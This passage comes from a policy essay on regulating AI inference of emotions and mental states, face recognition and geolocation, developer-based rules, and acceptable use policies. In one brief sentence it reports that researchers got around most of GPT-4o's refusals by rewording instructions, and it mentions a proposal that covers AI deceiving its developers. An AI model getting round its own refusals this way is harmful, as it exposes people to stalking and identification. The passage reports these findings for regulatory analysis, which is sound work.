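| Tier 3 | A major decision such as hiring, no real freedom to refuse, or a foreseeable error that is serious and hard to reverse | Validate the actual use; provide independent review, a way to challenge the result and a person who can overrule it |
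| Presumptive ban | Automated interventions without consent that could override someone's choices; hidden or coerced inference of a core attribute, such as mental health, for a major decision or manipulation | Stop, unless the law grants a narrow exception |

An employer who had an assistant score Nora's emotional stability would fall under Tier 3 whether the assistant used her video or her essays. It would no longer matter whether other software had first turned her voice into text. If the employer hid the test, the presumptive ban would probably apply, because hiring is a major decision and her mental stability is arguably a core attribute. The ban might also apply if Nora knew about the test but had no other way to apply for the job. To stay in Tier 3, the employer would have to tell her about the test and offer an ordinary interview as an alternative.

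By itself, the proposal would treat the classroom webcam more leniently than the AI Act does. Pupils can't easily refuse to be on camera, which would put the teacher's boredom monitor in Tier 3, but a moment of boredom probably isn't a core attribute. Horiuchi would leave stronger existing law in place, so Article 5 would still ban the monitor.

The proposal handles unprompted remarks well. If a meeting assistant's summary describes Nora as evasive, it presents a judgement about her mind, even if neither the assistant's vendor nor the employer wanted one. Both would then have duties. The provider of the underlying model wouldn't have to validate every inference its customers draw, but its duties would grow if it marketed the function, knew of a specific foreseeable deployment or controlled an important safeguard.

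Horiuchi considers regulating only activities and uses to be the most serious alternative to his trigger. He agrees that such rules should take priority wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly. His trigger applies earlier, before an employer has received a score or while the score is passing from one company to another. This is useful because a person can challenge a score more easily before someone has acted on it. But he acknowledges that the tiers are provisional, and nobody has tested whether companies would sort themselves into them honestly.

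The trigger covers lie detection, since a judgement about honesty concerns what someone believes or intends, but it doesn't cover faces, places or sexual images. Legislators could write a similar trigger for location that applies whenever software estimates where an identifiable person lives or is staying, whether from a GPS signal or a photograph. This would avoid the dispute over California's phrase "derived from a device".

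### Could the 2026 test cover faces and places?

For general-purpose systems, the EU's ban on sexual images depends on whether the outcome is foreseeable and whether safeguards are missing. Developers can foresee just as easily that people will use their models to identify strangers and find where someone lives. The difficulty in extending the test to these uses is defining the outcome that the safeguards must prevent.

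Sexual images are the easier case. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that making a model refuse all intimate images is a worthwhile trade for many developers, because users lose much less when it refuses to make nudes than when it refuses to write emails. The developer can't block only the images made without consent, because the model has no information about whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed those images as an exception to their argument because they thought a model could refuse to make them, and they corrected this after a reader pointed out the problem.

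Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests to undress someone in a photograph, and 9,500 lack that person's consent. Refusing them all blocks 500 lawful requests. If the service also receives 10,000 requests to work out where a photograph was taken, and 500 come from people looking for someone who doesn't want to be found, refusing all of these blocks 9,500 lawful requests. The numbers are invented, but the real proportions very probably differ in the same direction.

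Consent is also harder to show for finding where a photo was taken than for making a nude image, where the person shown is the obvious one to ask. A street photo may show 30 strangers, and a photo of a house may show nobody. It isn't clear whether the photographer, the owner or the tenant should decide if a chatbot may say where the house is.

Legislators could deal with some of these problems by defining the outcome narrowly. For faces, the outcome could be naming a private individual from the face alone, with exceptions for public figures and for people who have agreed to let a user's assistant recognise them. Regulators could test for this quite easily with photographs of volunteers. The narrow definition would also preserve some of the help that blind users lose when assistants refuse to name anyone.

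For places, the restricted outcome could be locating a private home more precisely than its town or district. Models could then help locate most holiday photographs, but the limit would still hinder the reporter. A model also can't always tell a home from an office.

Even with narrow definitions, the requirement that safeguards "reliably prevent" the outcome would be hard to meet, since Luo and colleagues got around most of GPT-4o's non-answers just by changing the instructions. If courts read "reliably" strictly, the extended ban could cover almost every assistant that is good at describing streets. If they read it loosely, they would also weaken the requirement for sexual images.

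A better solution would be to adopt the safeguards without the ban. Providers would have to take reasonable measures to prevent their systems from naming private individuals and locating homes, and to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Fines would be lower than those for prohibited practices. The European Union already suggests in recital 12 that providers who keep control of a system, for example through a website, could follow up and report misuse, provided they respect privacy law. Following up on misuse would suit geolocation better than a filter that has to judge each request separately.

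The half of the ban that applies to users would help less, because it covers people at home mainly through national criminal law, and working out where someone took a photograph usually isn't a crime.

### Regulating the developer

Legislators could regulate large developers as companies, rather than regulating models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this for the most advanced AI. Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this approach to financial regulation, in which a bank's size can determine its duties even as its products change.

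One advantage is that the law wouldn't need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and update their models, so a rule that applied to each new release would have to specify which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have large developers report regularly whether they had found major new capabilities in any of their systems, and how they had looked for them. This would suit unplanned capabilities well. If the rule listed geolocation among the abilities that matter, a developer whose model became much better at locating homes after an update would have to report it.

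Their proposal, however, addresses different risks, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that deceives its developers, and it excludes narrow systems such as face recognition. A spending threshold would also miss many of the people behind the abuses in the five cases. It wouldn't cover the nudification app, the company that runs an unfiltered website on someone else's model, or the person who retrains a small open model to find homes.

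Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on the developer. They note that small companies can build very influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a threshold based on a company's overall size could cover an established firm that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI development would leave out the established firm but also miss a capable newcomer that spends little. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities might spread to less advanced systems, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those.

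A company could also try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be fairly easy to stop, because other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one and few companies are large enough to need to do this.

### Developers' own rules

Developers already impose use-based rules on their customers through acceptable use policies. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of general-purpose models and found 127 distinct restrictions. Privacy and child abuse or harm to children each appeared in 21 policies, but only seven policies explicitly restricted surveillance. Anthropic's policy listed 69 restrictions, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, listed 14. A customer turned away by one provider could therefore look for another whose policy didn't mention the practice.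 The figures date from April 2024, and many of the policies have probably changed.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the AI Office and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman notes that it doesn't require providers to enforce them. China's 2023 rules for generative AI do require providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

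Private enforcement is a poor substitute for law. Developers alone decide what is acceptable, and Klyman found that they rarely disclose how they enforce their decisions. The contract is between the provider and the user, so Marta can't normally enforce a term that forbids a stranger to work out where her photographs were taken. If the provider suspends a user's account by mistake, the user may have no independent body to appeal to. Strict enforcement can also hinder research, because a researcher testing how well a model finds people's homes uses it much as a stalker would.

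Providers can still detect some misuse that a model can't. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reviewing an account with hundreds of requests is easier than judging each request as it arrives. An account that submits 12 photographs of the same woman in one week looks different from one that submits 12 photographs of bomb damage. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

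Such a requirement would cover a company that runs an open model as a service, but not someone who runs one on a home computer. It would also make providers examine more of what innocent users write and upload. A rule meant to protect people from surveillance by strangers could therefore increase surveillance by AI companies, so the rule would need to limit what providers may keep and who may see it.

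Companies can also abandon rules they set for themselves. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, and no outside standard prevented it. Lawfare describes an American proposal for an industry body, supervised by a government agency, that would write binding rules for all developers of the most advanced models. Members could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. The proposal would make it harder for one company to weaken its rules alone, but the privacy of the people in the photographs would still depend on whether the industry considered it important.

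### Should laws name technologies at all?

The debate over laws for particular technologies began long before general-purpose AI. A technology-neutral law describes conduct or its result without specifying the tool. In *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued that technology is usually a poor target for regulation, because reasons to regulate, such as harm or unfairness, apply whether or not the conduct involves a new device. In her view, new technology matters because it can make existing rules uncertain, too broad, too narrow or obsolete, and legislators should ask which of these has happened.

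Lie detector laws support Bennett Moses's argument. The list of machines in the US federal law probably doesn't cover a chatbot that judges from a transcript whether someone is lying, but the broader wording of the Massachusetts law fits such a chatbot well.

But a completely neutral rule can cover too much. Teachers routinely notice that pupils are bored, and interviewers can hardly avoid noticing that an applicant is nervous. A law against inferring emotions at work or in school by any means would ban these ordinary observations. Horiuchi's trigger therefore excludes "unaided human interpretation". AI makes it easy to draw such inferences about everyone, all the time, and to keep a record of them. A rule aimed at that change has to mention the tool, even if it says only "software".

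Paul Ohm, an American expert on surveillance law, defended technology-specific laws in *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He argued that a law written for one technology becomes outdated as the technology changes, so legislators must decide again how much power the police should have. A neutral law extends to new tools without that debate. In 2001, for example, Congress expanded a law on recording dialled telephone numbers to cover routing and addressing information on the internet, which can reveal much more about a person.

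Ohm was writing about laws that permit surveillance, and his argument is weaker for laws that restrict it. A technology-neutral permission gives the police more power with each new tool, whereas a technology-neutral restriction protects more people. For example, the GDPR's test for personal data covers more photographs as models improve. This suggests writing bans in broad terms and their exceptions in specific ones. The AI Act does the opposite with live face recognition by the police, because its ban applies only when the system uses a reference database.

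Ohm's argument also depends on legislators revisiting laws that are out of date. The EU did so quickly, adopting its new ban about six months after the Grok episode, but the US Congress has left the definition of a lie detector largely unchanged since 1988.
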